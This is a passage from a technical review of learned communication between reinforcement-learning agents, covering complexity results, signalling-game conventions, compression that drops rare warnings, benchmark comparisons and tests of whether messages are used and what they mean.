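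When sending messages reduces the agents' reward, the worst case is as hard as with no messages, because the penalty might be too high for the agents ever to send one. Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that if the agents' observations together reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than sending the observations. An engineer can specify that format by hand, so under those conditions a learned code offers no extra reward to make up for being opaque. A learned code can do better when shorter messages carry smaller penalties. For example, two robots trying to meet might then earn more by sending one coordinate, or their distance from a landmark, than by sending a full position.

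More recent work asks what would make the problem tractable when messages do have a cost. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, maximise

J = E[Σ (rₕ − κₕ)],

where rₕ is the team's reward at step h and κₕ is the cost of what the agents share at that step. They assume that the team's combined observations are reasonably informative, so that different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations. That isn't enough by itself. The problem stays PSPACE-hard unless, even before any learned messages, each agent knows what the agents that influence it knew (a "quasi-classical" information structure).

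Liu and colleagues also require agents to decide what to share using only information that all the agents already have, because finding the best policy is NP-hard if the decision can depend on what an agent privately sees. With this and some technical conditions, they obtain quasi-polynomial-time algorithms for several classes of problem. The running time of these algorithms grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

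At the crossing, this condition would let A follow a rule such as "report the view at every approach", but not "send a signal only when the crossing is clear". The tractable version therefore excludes codes in which silence means something. This also seems good for safety, because B would know when to expect a report and could treat a missing one as a fault.

The hardness results mean that someone assessing a trained team usually can't expect proof that it has found the best joint policy. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result that even approximating the optimum is NEXP-hard in general. But these are worst cases, and a particular task may be easy, as the crossing is. An assessor also doesn't need the optimum, since even the best-scoring team can hurt people if the reward is badly chosen.

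### Why separately trained teams may not understand each other

The crossing is an example of a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. Both are rewarded when the act suits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives the simplest case, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Like the crossing, it has two perfect codes, and nothing in the game favours either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes conventions in general as "up to us" and not settled by human nature or the outside world.

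The number of equally rewarded codes grows quickly with the number of symbols. Suppose there are K meanings and K symbols, and any penalty for sending a symbol is the same for all of them. If we shuffle the symbols in a working code and change the receiver to match, every observation still leads to the same action, so the reward is unchanged. There are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 such codes, one for each way to assign the symbols. If two teams train separately and each settles on one of these codes at random, they agree with probability 1/K!. That is 1 in 2 for two symbols, 1 in 24 for four, and about 1 in 21 trillion for 16.

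This assumes that each team settles on a code at random. Two teams that start from the same network weights and train on the same episodes would end up with the same code, and real training may favour some codes over others. Two codes can also partly agree, but this doesn't help much, because two random codes agree on one symbol on average, however many symbols there are.

At the original crossing, where a pedestrian is present half the time, a partner with the opposite code makes B brake when the road is clear and drive on when someone is crossing. B's expected score is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5, compared with +0.5 with a matching partner and 0 if B ignores the message and brakes. If B believes with probability r that a new partner shares its code, following the message has an expected score of 0.5r − 5(1 − r). This is positive only when r is above 10/11, or about 91%, so below that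 B should ignore the message and brake.

Measuring how much information the messages carry would not reveal the mismatch. The usual measure is the mutual information between state and message:

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

The mutual information between A's messages and the state is zero when the two are unrelated. At this crossing it is 1 bit with either code, so it doesn't show whether B will interpret the messages correctly or as their opposites.

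So far this assumes that each team finds a perfect code of its own. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies players who choose each signal or act with a probability proportional to its past rewards. Earlier work had proved that with two equally likely states and two signals, these players always end up with a perfect code. Hu and colleagues prove that with more states, they can get stuck with a worse one. For example, with three states and three signals, the players may use two signals for "clear" and share the third between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The receiver then has to guess between pedestrian and cyclist, so the players succeed only two-thirds of the time.

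This proof also assumes that all states are equally likely, which is rarely true of dangers. In *Signals*, Skyrms calls unequal probabilities "bad news". If one state is much more common than the other, the sender may send the same signal whatever it sees while the receiver always does what suits the common state, and neither can do better by changing alone. The linguist Jäger finds a related problem when signals also differ in how much effort they take to send. In his evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread, a measurable share of starting points leads to codes that are not the best available.

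Building codes from reusable parts would reduce the number of possible codes. Sixteen meanings made up of four yes-or-no features could use one binary symbol per feature, which leaves 4! × 2⁴ = 384 possible codes instead of 21 trillion. Two agents that hadn't trained together would still probably use different codes. Even when a message is built from parts, the receiver may not interpret it part by part. In the standard signalling models that Freeborn examines, the receiver learns each combination as a unit, so losing one part of a message also destroys the information in the rest. The receivers he proposes learn from each part separately and can still use the parts that remain.

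An engineered standard lets strangers communicate by publishing the code. Agents can also be trained to agree on a code when they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposes one way to do this, which is to shuffle the symbols in every training episode.

### How compression can remove a rare warning

Designers often want short messages as well as useful ones. The information bottleneck, which Charalambous and colleagues include among the main tools for deciding what is worth sending, puts a price on information:

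objective = E[reward] − β · I(M; O)

Here I(M; O) is the mutual information between the message and the sender's observation, and β is the reward that one bit must add to be worth sending. The penalty per bit is the same whatever the bit is about.

Suppose a pedestrian is now present with probability q, and q is below 1/11. Without a message, B's best policy is to drive on, with an expected score of 1 − 11q. With a full warning system, B brakes whenever someone is there and scores 1 − q. The warning therefore gains 10q. Since A's message reveals its observation completely, the information it carries is

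H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

Sending nothing beats sending the full warning once β is above 10q/H(q).

| Chance of a pedestrian, q | Gain from the warning | Information in bits | Dropped when β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 1.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0114 | 0.88 |

If a designer sets β to 1 for all three crossings, the warning remains at the first two but disappears at the third, which is the quietest. B then drives through that crossing every time, even though someone is on it in one of every thousand approaches.

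The reason is that rare events are more informative. A warning that a pedestrian is present conveys log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 4.3 bits when q is 0.05 and about 10 bits when q is 0.001. The objective therefore penalizes each warning more when the danger is rarer, even though the warning prevents the same 10 points of harm.

The original crossing, where q is one half, loses its message even sooner, once β is above 0.5. B then goes back to braking every time, which wastes time but hurts nobody. When q is below 1/11, however, B drives on by default, so losing the message is dangerous.

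These thresholds compare a full warning with none. A could also report some pedestrians and miss others, which scores better than either extreme for some values of β. With partial warnings allowed, sending some signal is worthwhile until β reaches about 6.4 at q = 0.05 and about 1.13 at q = 0.001. As β rises, the rarer warning still disappears first, and it becomes unreliable before it disappears.

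How much this matters depends on the size of β relative to the harm. With β at 0.01, pedestrians would not realistically be rare enough for the warning to disappear. But a designer might choose β by raising it until the average score visibly drops. At q = 0.001, losing every warning lowers B's average only from 0.999 to 0.989, which is easy to miss in noisy test results.

Charging for each message instead of each bit avoids the effect. If A sends a signal only when it sees a pedestrian, at a cost of c each time, the average cost is cq and the average gain is 10q. The warning is then worth sending whenever c is below 10, however rare pedestrians are. Pynadath and Tambe analyse a similar rule from a system called STEAM, in which an agent tells its teammates that a shared goal has been reached if

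τ · C_mt > C_c.

Here τ is the probability that the team will lose coordination without the message, C_mt is the cost of losing coordination, and C_c is the cost of sending the message. They found that STEAM tends to communicate more than necessary, which may be better than communicating too little when people could be hurt. At the crossing, though, such a rule is safe only if no warnings are lost.

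### What the theorems leave open about a trained network

None of these results guarantees anything about a particular network after training. The time and sample bounds that Liu and colleagues prove apply to their own algorithms, not to a team trained with DIAL or TarMAC. The results on signalling games describe very simple learners as the number of rounds goes to infinity, whereas engineers stop training a deep network after a finite number of episodes, whatever code it has reached by then.

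A network trained with an information bottleneck may not reach the optimum of that objective. It might keep a warning that the formula would drop, or never learn one that the formula would keep because training included too few examples. With q at 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand training episodes contain no pedestrian.

The models also assume a complete list of states and observations. A's real camera will eventually record something that wasn't in the simulator, such as a person lying on the crossing. A's network will still output a 1 or a 0, and none of the theorems here determines which.

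## Simulation experiments on performance and message cost

Theory does not determine how good a code a particular team will learn, so researchers measure it in simulation. In the basic experiment, they train one team with messages and one without, then compare their scores. A large gap can mean that the messages are valuable, but it can also mean that the silent team trained badly or that one channel carried far more bits than another. A comparison from 2025 has both problems.

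### The usual test worlds

In Traffic Junction, cars cross a junction on a grid, and at each step every car either moves one cell or brakes. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, used a small version with five cars on a 7 by 7 grid and episodes of 20 steps. Each car observes only the cells next to it, and the team loses a point for every collision. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses a 14 by 14 grid. The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes without a collision, which does not measure how long the cars waited.

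In Predator-Prey, several predators with limited vision search a grid for prey. Researchers report either the number of steps to a capture or the total reward. In some versions the predators lose points for acting alone.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited sight range, the game's program controls the enemy, and the score is the share of battles won. *TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used its successor, SMACv2, which varies the units from battle to battle so that a team can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. A win counts the same whether the team loses one unit or all but one, so the win rate would be a poor measure for robots that work near people.

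### How much messages add

A score is easier to interpret when compared with two reference points. *HiComm* (2026) compares communicating agents with a floor, where agents have only their own partial view, and a ceiling, where they observe everything. If the floor is 50%, the ceiling is 90% and the communicating team scores 80%, communication has closed three quarters of the gap.

The size of that gap can depend on a single setting. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), predators managed without messages when the penalty for uncooperative behaviour was 0.5, but could not solve the task without them when it was 0.75. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a joint attack gives a reward of 1 and a lone attack incurs the penalty. Attacking then has a positive expected reward if the chance that a partner joins in is above 33% with the smaller penalty, or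 above 43% with the larger one. Without messages, a predator that is 40% sure its partner will join in should attack in the first case but not in the second.

In the same experiments, CommNet and TarMAC did well on some tasks and failed completely on others. Learned communication has no typical gain that an engineer could expect on a new task.

### What the messages cost

Researchers measure message cost in different units. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 Traffic Junction experiments, a CommNet message is a list of 128 numbers, or 4,096 bits. A team can reduce communication by sending fewer messages, shorter lists or less precise numbers, and researchers who measure only one of these can miss an increase in another. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) sets a single limit that covers message length, the number of rounds per step and the share of the team that receives each message.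 Sending 64 numbers to a quarter of the team uses as much of this limit as sending 16 numbers to everyone.

Much smaller messages seem possible in these simulations. The method in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan and Yu, 2025) matched or beat other methods with 67% to 83% fewer numbers per message. Simply cutting numbers from each message made coordination worse, so Duan and Yu drew each message from a learned probability distribution and penalised that distribution for departing from an uninformative one.

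Farooq and Iqbal report that their codebook system improved on teams without messages by 181.8% while using 71.4% less bandwidth. This relative gain is hard to interpret without the starting point, because a rise in success rate from 11% to 31% and a rise from 22% to 62% would both be gains of 181.8%.

Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, first train a team with unlimited messages and then remove the ones it doesn't need. They estimate the value of agent i's message by hiding it from all the receivers and letting them choose again:

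ΔQᵢ = Q(actions with the message) − Q(actions without it)

Further training weakens the messages with low values, while a second loss term keeps the agents' own estimates close to the original ones. The method cut bandwidth by 80% to 90% and performed comparably to leading methods. Unlike an influence bonus, it gives no credit to a message that changes the receiver's actions for the worse.

The method also removes redundant messages. If two cars report the same pedestrian, hiding either report alone changes nothing, and Zuo and colleagues show that their training favours keeping exactly one. This is efficient in a simulator that delivers every message, but a real radio link can lose messages, and the second report would have served as a backup.

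### Plans against single bits

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) asked whether engineers should give messages a structure or leave them entirely to training. Two agents on a grid have up to 200 steps to stand on two different goals at the same time. Each knows its own coordinates but sees its partner or a goal only within two cells. The team earns 1 for success, loses 0.01 per step and loses 0.1 when both agents stand on the same goal.

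One system sends a single learned bit per step. In the other, each agent simulates its next three steps using its own policy and a learned model of how the situation changes after each action. Another network then compresses the simulated path into a message of eight symbols, each chosen from eight possible symbols.

| Grid | No messages | Learned one-bit message | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
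| 10 by 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 by 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that complex coordination needs engineered structure. They call the plan message engineered, but it is a learned protocol, because they chose what the message is computed from without assigning meanings to its symbols. The training loss they describe also has no term that compares the imagined steps with the agent's later actions. "Plan" is a reasonable guess at what the message contains, but they did not check it.

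The plan message's larger size does not seem to explain its advantage. Its eight symbols, each from a list of eight, allow 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) messages, or 24 bits, compared with one bit for the unstructured message. But Hill and colleagues also trained the unstructured system with larger messages, up to four symbols from a list of 100, or about 26.6 bits. Only a single symbol with two or three possible values got above a 1% success rate, and even a two-bit message did not.

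The larger messages didn't fail for lack of capacity, since a sender with two bits can keep one constant and still send anything it could with one bit. Hill and colleagues suggest that having more possible messages adds noise to the learning signal and makes it harder to credit the right message. This supports their claim that structure helps learning. But a method that fails when given a second bit is a weak baseline, and they did not compare the plan message with DIAL, TarMAC or any other established method.

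The 0% success rate for silent teams is more misleading. Even two agents moving at random on the 10 by 10 grid should succeed in roughly 3% of episodes, because they have 200 steps and a 2 in 10,000 chance of being on the two goals at each one.

A hand-written rule could do far better. Each agent could walk a loop along the third row, down one side, back along the eighth row and up the other side. The loop takes 28 moves and passes within two cells of every square. If each agent stops at the first free goal it finds, and one always gives way when both head for the same goal, they should finish well within 200 steps without exchanging messages. The 0% therefore reflects a failure of training, and the gap between 0% and 99.9% doesn't measure how much the messages help.

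Hill and colleagues also do not report error bars or the number of training runs, and they blanked the messages only in the one-bit system on a smaller grid.

### The same question at equal bandwidth

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran a fairer test. They gave an engineered sender and a learned sender two bits per decision and trained each system 25 times from random starting points (seeds). In each of three physics simulations, one agent observes which of four values a hidden variable has, and the other has to act on that value. The engineered sender uses a fixed symbol for each value. Chauhan and Bera describe the size of Hill and colleagues' plan message as unknown, but the settings listed at the end of Hill and colleagues' paper give it.

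| Simulation | No messages | Learned, 2 bits | Engineered, 2 bits | Unrestricted channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone guides a ground vehicle | 0.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Two arms move one bar, and one arm cannot see the target | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The humanoids don't need messages because each can feel through the handles where the other is going. The drone's score of 0.0% without messages again results from failed training, but Chauhan and Bera noticed this and wrote a controller that scores 24% without messages, which they use as the baseline.

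The engineered sender closed 90% of the gap between silence and the unrestricted channel, while the learned sender closed 14%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both had the same four symbols, so bandwidth can't explain the difference. When Chauhan and Bera started the learned system with a receiver taken from an engineered run, it reached 85.7%. The networks could use and keep a good code, but they usually didn't find one when learning from scratch. RIAL did somewhat better with the same two bits, reaching 69.1%, but still fell well short of the engineered sender.

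The engineered sender's task was easy because the researchers knew exactly which fact the receiver lacked and had one symbol for each value that fact could take. The experiment doesn't test whether learning would do better when the designer doesn't know what the receiver lacks.

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, reports the opposite result, but the paper is weak evidence that learned codes beat designed ones. Two agents had to meet at a treasure on a 5 by 5 grid. Over ten runs, they took 28.7 steps on average with a learned four-symbol code and 43.2 with a fixed one. But both agents could see the treasure and started at most eight moves from it, so each could have walked there and waited without messages. Both teams were therefore far from solving a very easy task. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code, although the maximum for four symbols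 is 2.

### Indices of efficiency

A single number that combines performance and cost would make methods easier to compare. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, the same three researchers who ran the Traffic Junction experiments of 2026, proposed three, in which S is the success rate:

- The information entropy efficiency index is IEI = H/S, where H is the average entropy of a message. Lower is better.
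- The specialisation efficiency index is SEI = ξ/S, where ξ is the average cosine similarity between different agents' messages, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Lower is better.
- The topology efficiency index is TEI = S/C, where C is the number of messages sent. Higher is better.

The entropy in the first index is an unusual one. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues explains that they treat the relative sizes of the numbers in a message as if they were probabilities:

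pₖ = |mₖ| / Σ|mⱼ| and H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy index measures how concentrated a message is. A message of four equal numbers has an entropy of 2 bits, and a message with only one nonzero number has an entropy of 0. The messages (5, 0, 0, 0) and (−5, 0, 0, 0) therefore both have zero entropy, even if one means "clear" and the other "occupied". Without further compression, a low-entropy message takes as many bits to send as a high-entropy message of the same length.

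The 2025 training loss adds two terms, which are slightly modified versions of IEI and SEI. The 2026 experiments used IEI alone. Both sets of experiments tested five methods with five cars. In the table, GA-Comm is the G2ANet design, and "two rounds" means that the cars exchanged messages twice per step and were trained without the extra loss terms.

| Method | 2025: one round | 2025: with indices | 2025: two rounds | 2026: one round | 2026: with IEI | 2026: two rounds |
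|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 72% | 99% | 99% | 74.8% | 91.6% | 99.9% |
| GA-Comm | 96% | 99% | 95% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| TarMAC | 79% | 95% | 97% | 78.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| MAGIC | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IC3Net | 88% | 100% | 88% | 87.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

With the indices, success rose in nine of the ten comparisons between one-round teams. The exception was GA-Comm in 2026, although the paper describes an improvement for all five methods. A second round of messages often helped as much as the indices did, but required roughly twice as much communication.

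The efficiency gains come mostly from higher success rates. In the 2025 results, CommNet's TEI rose from 8.79 to 13.47 and IC3Net's from 12.39 to 14.48, in units of 10⁻⁷. Dividing S by TEI gives the number of messages, which fell by about 10% for CommNet and by 3% or less for the other four methods. In the 2026 results, IC3Net sent slightly more messages with IEI in its loss, about 699,000 per training epoch compared with 682,000 without it.

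IEI has the same weakness. CommNet's IEI fell from 7.5 to 5.5 in 2026, a 27% improvement, but multiplying each value by the success rate shows that the entropy fell by only about 11%. Papers therefore need to report these indices with the raw success rate and message count, or a reader can't tell which of them changed.

SEI would also need care in a safety-critical system because it penalizes similar messages, and two cars that see the same pedestrian probably should send similar warnings.

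### Written rules for whom to ask

Some earlier work made part of the communication readable. Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, trained simulated agents to reach their goals without colliding, and wanted each agent to exchange messages with only a few others. Learning this by reward alone is hard, because an agent in a team of ten has 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of partners at every step. They worked in three stages:

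1. They trained a network in which every agent hears every other agent and weights the messages, much as in TarMAC.
2. They searched for a short program that picks a few partners for each agent, reproduces the network's actions as closely as possible and keeps down the number of links of the busiest agent.
3. They retrained the network with only those partners.

In one resulting program, each agent asks the nearest agent within a certain range of directions and a randomly chosen agent more than 3.41 units away. The first request helps it avoid its neighbours, and the second lets it find out where the other group is heading. The random choice spreads the requests across agents, because identical agents that follow a fixed rule tend to ask the same agent.

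Over 20 seeds, the programs performed about as well as full communication on two tasks and slightly worse on a third, with far fewer links. An engineer can read and check the programs to see which agents communicate with each other, but the messages were still unlabelled lists of numbers, so their meaning remains unclear.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Wittner compared 29 publications from 2016 to 2025 and found no single best method. Teams in which every agent receives every other agent's messages consistently outperform teams that don't communicate, but their communication overhead grows quickly with team size. Agents that signal only through their actions need no communication channel, but they often perform worse. In one exception, researchers gradually removed the channel during training, and the agents eventually performed about as well without it, provided their paths were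 not entirely independent. This fits Chauhan and Bera's finding that physical contact can replace messages.

Wittner's comparison is a review of the literature, so it has the same weaknesses as the experiments it covers. The publications rarely measure bandwidth, running time or memory in a standard way. Researchers who propose a new method usually also run its rivals, and they have more reason to tune their own. Even honest reruns can differ enough to change whether a new method beats an old one. Two-round IC3Net scored 88% in the 2025 experiments of Zhang and colleagues and almost 100% in their 2026 ones. Chauhan and Bera guard against unfair comparisons better than most, since they ran seven published learners in a common set-up and report that two of them beat their own channel on the drone task.

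The number of seeds matters because training often either works or fails outright. A method that works on half its seeds has a one-in-eight chance of working on all three seeds in an experiment, and would then look reliable. The 2026 efficiency study used three seeds and reports the best result reached during training. CommNet's success rate in that study had a standard deviation of 29 points, so its 17-point gain from IEI could be due to chance.

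Most of these comparisons also involve only two agents or five cars, and the agents face the same conditions in testing as in training. Yu and colleagues changed only how far units can see, training teams of five at a fifth of the normal range and testing them at five times the normal range. On one map, their own method, which they had designed for such changes, won 41% of battles. The four other methods, three of which use messages, each won less than 10%.

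The simulated channels are usually perfect, so agents get no training in handling lost messages. A high success rate in such a simulator doesn't measure how well they would perform when messages fail to arrive.

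## Tests of whether messages are used and what they mean

If a team scores higher with a channel than without one, the channel helps, but the score doesn't show what the agents tell each other. At the crossing, two opposite codes both earn 0.5. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes two cars that can't see each other and must cross the same junction. They could send their exact coordinates at every step or just announce when they enter and leave, and either code could prevent a collision. The difference matters if a message is lost, because a car that sends coordinates sends new ones at the next step, whereas a car that announces its entry does so only once.

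When agents perform better with a channel, the gain might not come from the messages' content. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that a channel adds capacity to the networks, which can help them learn even if they never communicate through it. It also describes agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever the messages contained.

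### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a receiver behaves differently after a message than it would after a blank one. Most of the earlier measures the paper reviews cover only positive signalling.

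One of these is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The probabilities are frequencies counted over many episodes. SC is zero when the message does not help predict the action. An agent with zero SC may still be signalling, because its message can report an observation instead. Car A has no move that matters at the crossing, so its SC is zero even though its bit reports the view perfectly.

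For listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The tester freezes a situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and compares the resulting action probabilities:

CIC = average over situations of Σ p(m) p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

Here o is what the receiver observes, and p(a | o) is the probability that it takes action a, averaged over the messages. If B obeys A's bit and the tester gives both values of the bit equal weight, CIC is 1 bit. If B ignores the bit, CIC is 0.

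The published algorithm takes the weights p(m) from the sender's policy in that situation. A always sends 1 when the crossing is clear, so 1 would get all the weight and CIC would be 0, even though B obeys every message. With such a predictable sender, the tester should weight the messages equally.

### Messages that predicted actions and changed almost nothing

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which two players choose actions at the same time and each player has a table that gives its reward. The agents' interests only partly overlapped. Each agent saw both tables and could send one symbol before acting. The agents didn't learn to communicate when the tables stayed the same from round to round, but when the researchers drew new tables at random every round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves.

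The researchers then trained new pairs of agents, replacing their messages with random symbols before delivery. The original messages could not influence the other agent, yet they predicted the sender's actions just as well.

| Training | SC, 2 actions each | SC, 4 actions each | SC, 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
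| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards hardly changed either. In the smallest game the average was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones.

The CIC results agree. The formula gives 0 when a message has no effect, but the published minimum values are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols. The influence averaged only 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 above those minimums. Changing the message made little or no difference in 89% of the smallest games and almost 100% of the largest.

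The last two rows of the table show that the false signal came mostly from the agents' shared layers. Each agent had one network with an action output and a message output. Learning to choose good actions made the shared layers separate situations that called for different actions. The message output read from the same layers, so its symbols also tended to differ between those situations, even when its own weights stayed random. With separate networks for actions and messages, most of the correlation disappeared, though some remained in the middle-sized game.

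The receivers had little to gain from the messages because they could already see both reward tables. Lowe and colleagues trained extra networks to predict the other player's action, and adding that player's message as an input did not significantly improve the predictions.

Shared layers are common in reinforcement learning, so the same thing could happen in a driving system. An engineer might notice that a car sends 1 just before it brakes and write "1 = braking" in the manual, without ever finding out that the message doesn't affect what the other cars do.

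### How an average can hide listening

Instantaneous coordination, an earlier measure of listening, can lead to the opposite mistake. It uses the SC formula with the receiver's action in place of the sender's. It also averages over situations before comparing anything, so it can miss a receiver whose response to the same message depends on the situation.

Suppose car A announces which of two lanes it will take. Car B takes the same lane when it is following A in a convoy and the other lane when it is overtaking A. Each situation occurs 50 times, and A picks each lane half the time.

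| A's message | B's situation | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Convoy | 25 | 0 |
| Right | Convoy | 0 | 25 |
| Left | Overtaking | 0 | 25 |
| Right | Overtaking | 25 | 0 |

Across the two situations combined, B goes left 25 times and right 25 times after each message. Every combination of message and action has probability ¼, which equals the message's probability times the action's (½ × ½), so each logarithm is log 1 = 0 and the measured coordination is zero. Within each situation, however, the message completely determines B's lane. CIC gives 1 bit because it compares the messages within each situation before averaging.

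Listening can also be limited to a few moments. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) trained two agents to keep two balls in play in a version of Pong, and two others to collect targets before they expired. No agent could see its partner. At every step, the researchers tried the other possible messages on the receiver and recorded the largest change in its action probabilities. These changes came in spikes. The researchers then replaced messages with noise at selected moments and measured how many steps the team lasted before its first miss.

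| Messages (one symbol each) | Pong | Collecting targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real throughout | 844 | 231 |
| Noise when the receiver was insensitive | 803 | 256 |
| Noise when the receiver was sensitive | 444 | 47 |
| Noise throughout | 460 | 47 |

Noise at the sensitive moments caused nearly all the harm. This test is much stronger than an average correlation because it identifies when a message matters and then checks what happens without it. In a vehicle, those moments might be rare and the most dangerous.

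### The blanked-message test

Hill and colleagues tested for both correlation and causation in their one-bit system. They began with a 6 by 6 grid where both agents could see everything. Agent 1 moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% of the time after receiving a 1. They took this difference as evidence that messages influence the receiver.

But both agents saw the same goals, so the same pattern could appear even if the receiver ignored the messages. This would happen if the sender tends to send 0 when a goal is near the top and the receiver goes up because it sees that goal too. The pattern is also weak. If 0 and 1 are sent equally often, the published percentages imply that each message carries only about 0.025 bits of information about Agent 1's move.

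Their second test was an intervention. They took the trained agents and replaced every message with 0.

| What the agents could see | Success with real messages | Success with every message set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Only nearby cells | 31.89% | 30.26% |

With full observation, the average number of steps also rose slightly, from 4.39 to 4.43. Hill and colleagues conclude that this "confirms the messages are actively used for more effective coordination".

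The results are too weak to confirm that. Hill and colleagues don't say how many test episodes they ran. With 1,000 independent episodes per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points with full observation and 2.1 with partial observation, larger than the measured drops of 0.8 and 1.6 points. Ruling out chance at the usual 5% level would take roughly 12,000 episodes per condition with full observation and 6,000 with partial observation. Even that many episodes would account only for chance variation in testing, and a second training run might produce agents that rely on messages more or less.

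The results suggest that these agents would lose very little if every message arrived as 0, but they don't show that the agents ignore their messages. In this code 0 is an ordinary message, so replacing a message with 0 changes nothing when the sender would have sent 0 anyway. The agents might also use messages at a few moments that rarely decide the outcome.

Blanking messages can also exaggerate their role. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so a row of zeros may make them fail even if the real messages contained nothing useful. This is less of a concern for Hill and colleagues' single bit, since the receiver had often seen a 0, but it matters for systems that send long lists of numbers. Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring a channel's benefit by training separate teams with and without it. This avoids the unfamiliar input but again leaves open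 whether the channel merely helped the agents learn.

A better replacement is a real message from a different occasion. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used this method with language models that pass each other internal numerical representations instead of text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages written about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from content about the problem at hand. On school arithmetic, the overall effect of −1 point combined a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any message with a gain of 5.2 points from its content. The competition figures are rough because they come from one run on 60 problems.

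Hill and colleagues could run the same check by giving the receiver the bit sent at the same step of another episode. The receiver would then get its usual mix of 0s and 1s, but the bits would be unrelated to the current positions.

Researchers still often rely on weaker evidence. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by the gain in reward when communication is on, and speaker consistency by the similarity of messages about the same type of event. It also describes an episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and a teammate that cannot see the prey turns towards it on the next step. This is better evidence of listening than the reward gain because the teammate could not have reacted to the prey by sight, but it is only one episode.

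### Translating by matching beliefs

Designers can build messages for people to read from the start, but otherwise someone has to work out their meaning after training. Andreas and colleagues treat this as translation without a bilingual dictionary. Their principle is that a learned message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The procedure has four steps:

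1. Fit one model of which messages the agents send in each situation, and another of which phrases people use when they play the same game.
2. Sample situations from the game, along with others the speaker might be in, given what the listener can see.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what the listener should believe after the message and after each phrase.
4. Choose the phrase that gives the closest beliefs on average.

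The distance between a message z and a phrase z′ is

D = E[Σ p(x | z) log (p(x | z) / p(x | z′))],

where x is the speaker's situation and the beliefs also take account of what the listener sees. D is zero when the beliefs are identical.

A translation can be close by this measure and still mislead. Suppose one of A's messages implies a 10% chance that somebody is on the crossing, while "looks clear" implies 5% and "careful" implies 50%. Their distances from the message are 0.021 and 0.368, so the method picks "looks clear". But B should brake whenever the chance is above about 9%, so it would brake here, though a person reading the translation would expect it to drive on. If that person were driving, they would go ahead with a 10% chance of hitting someone.

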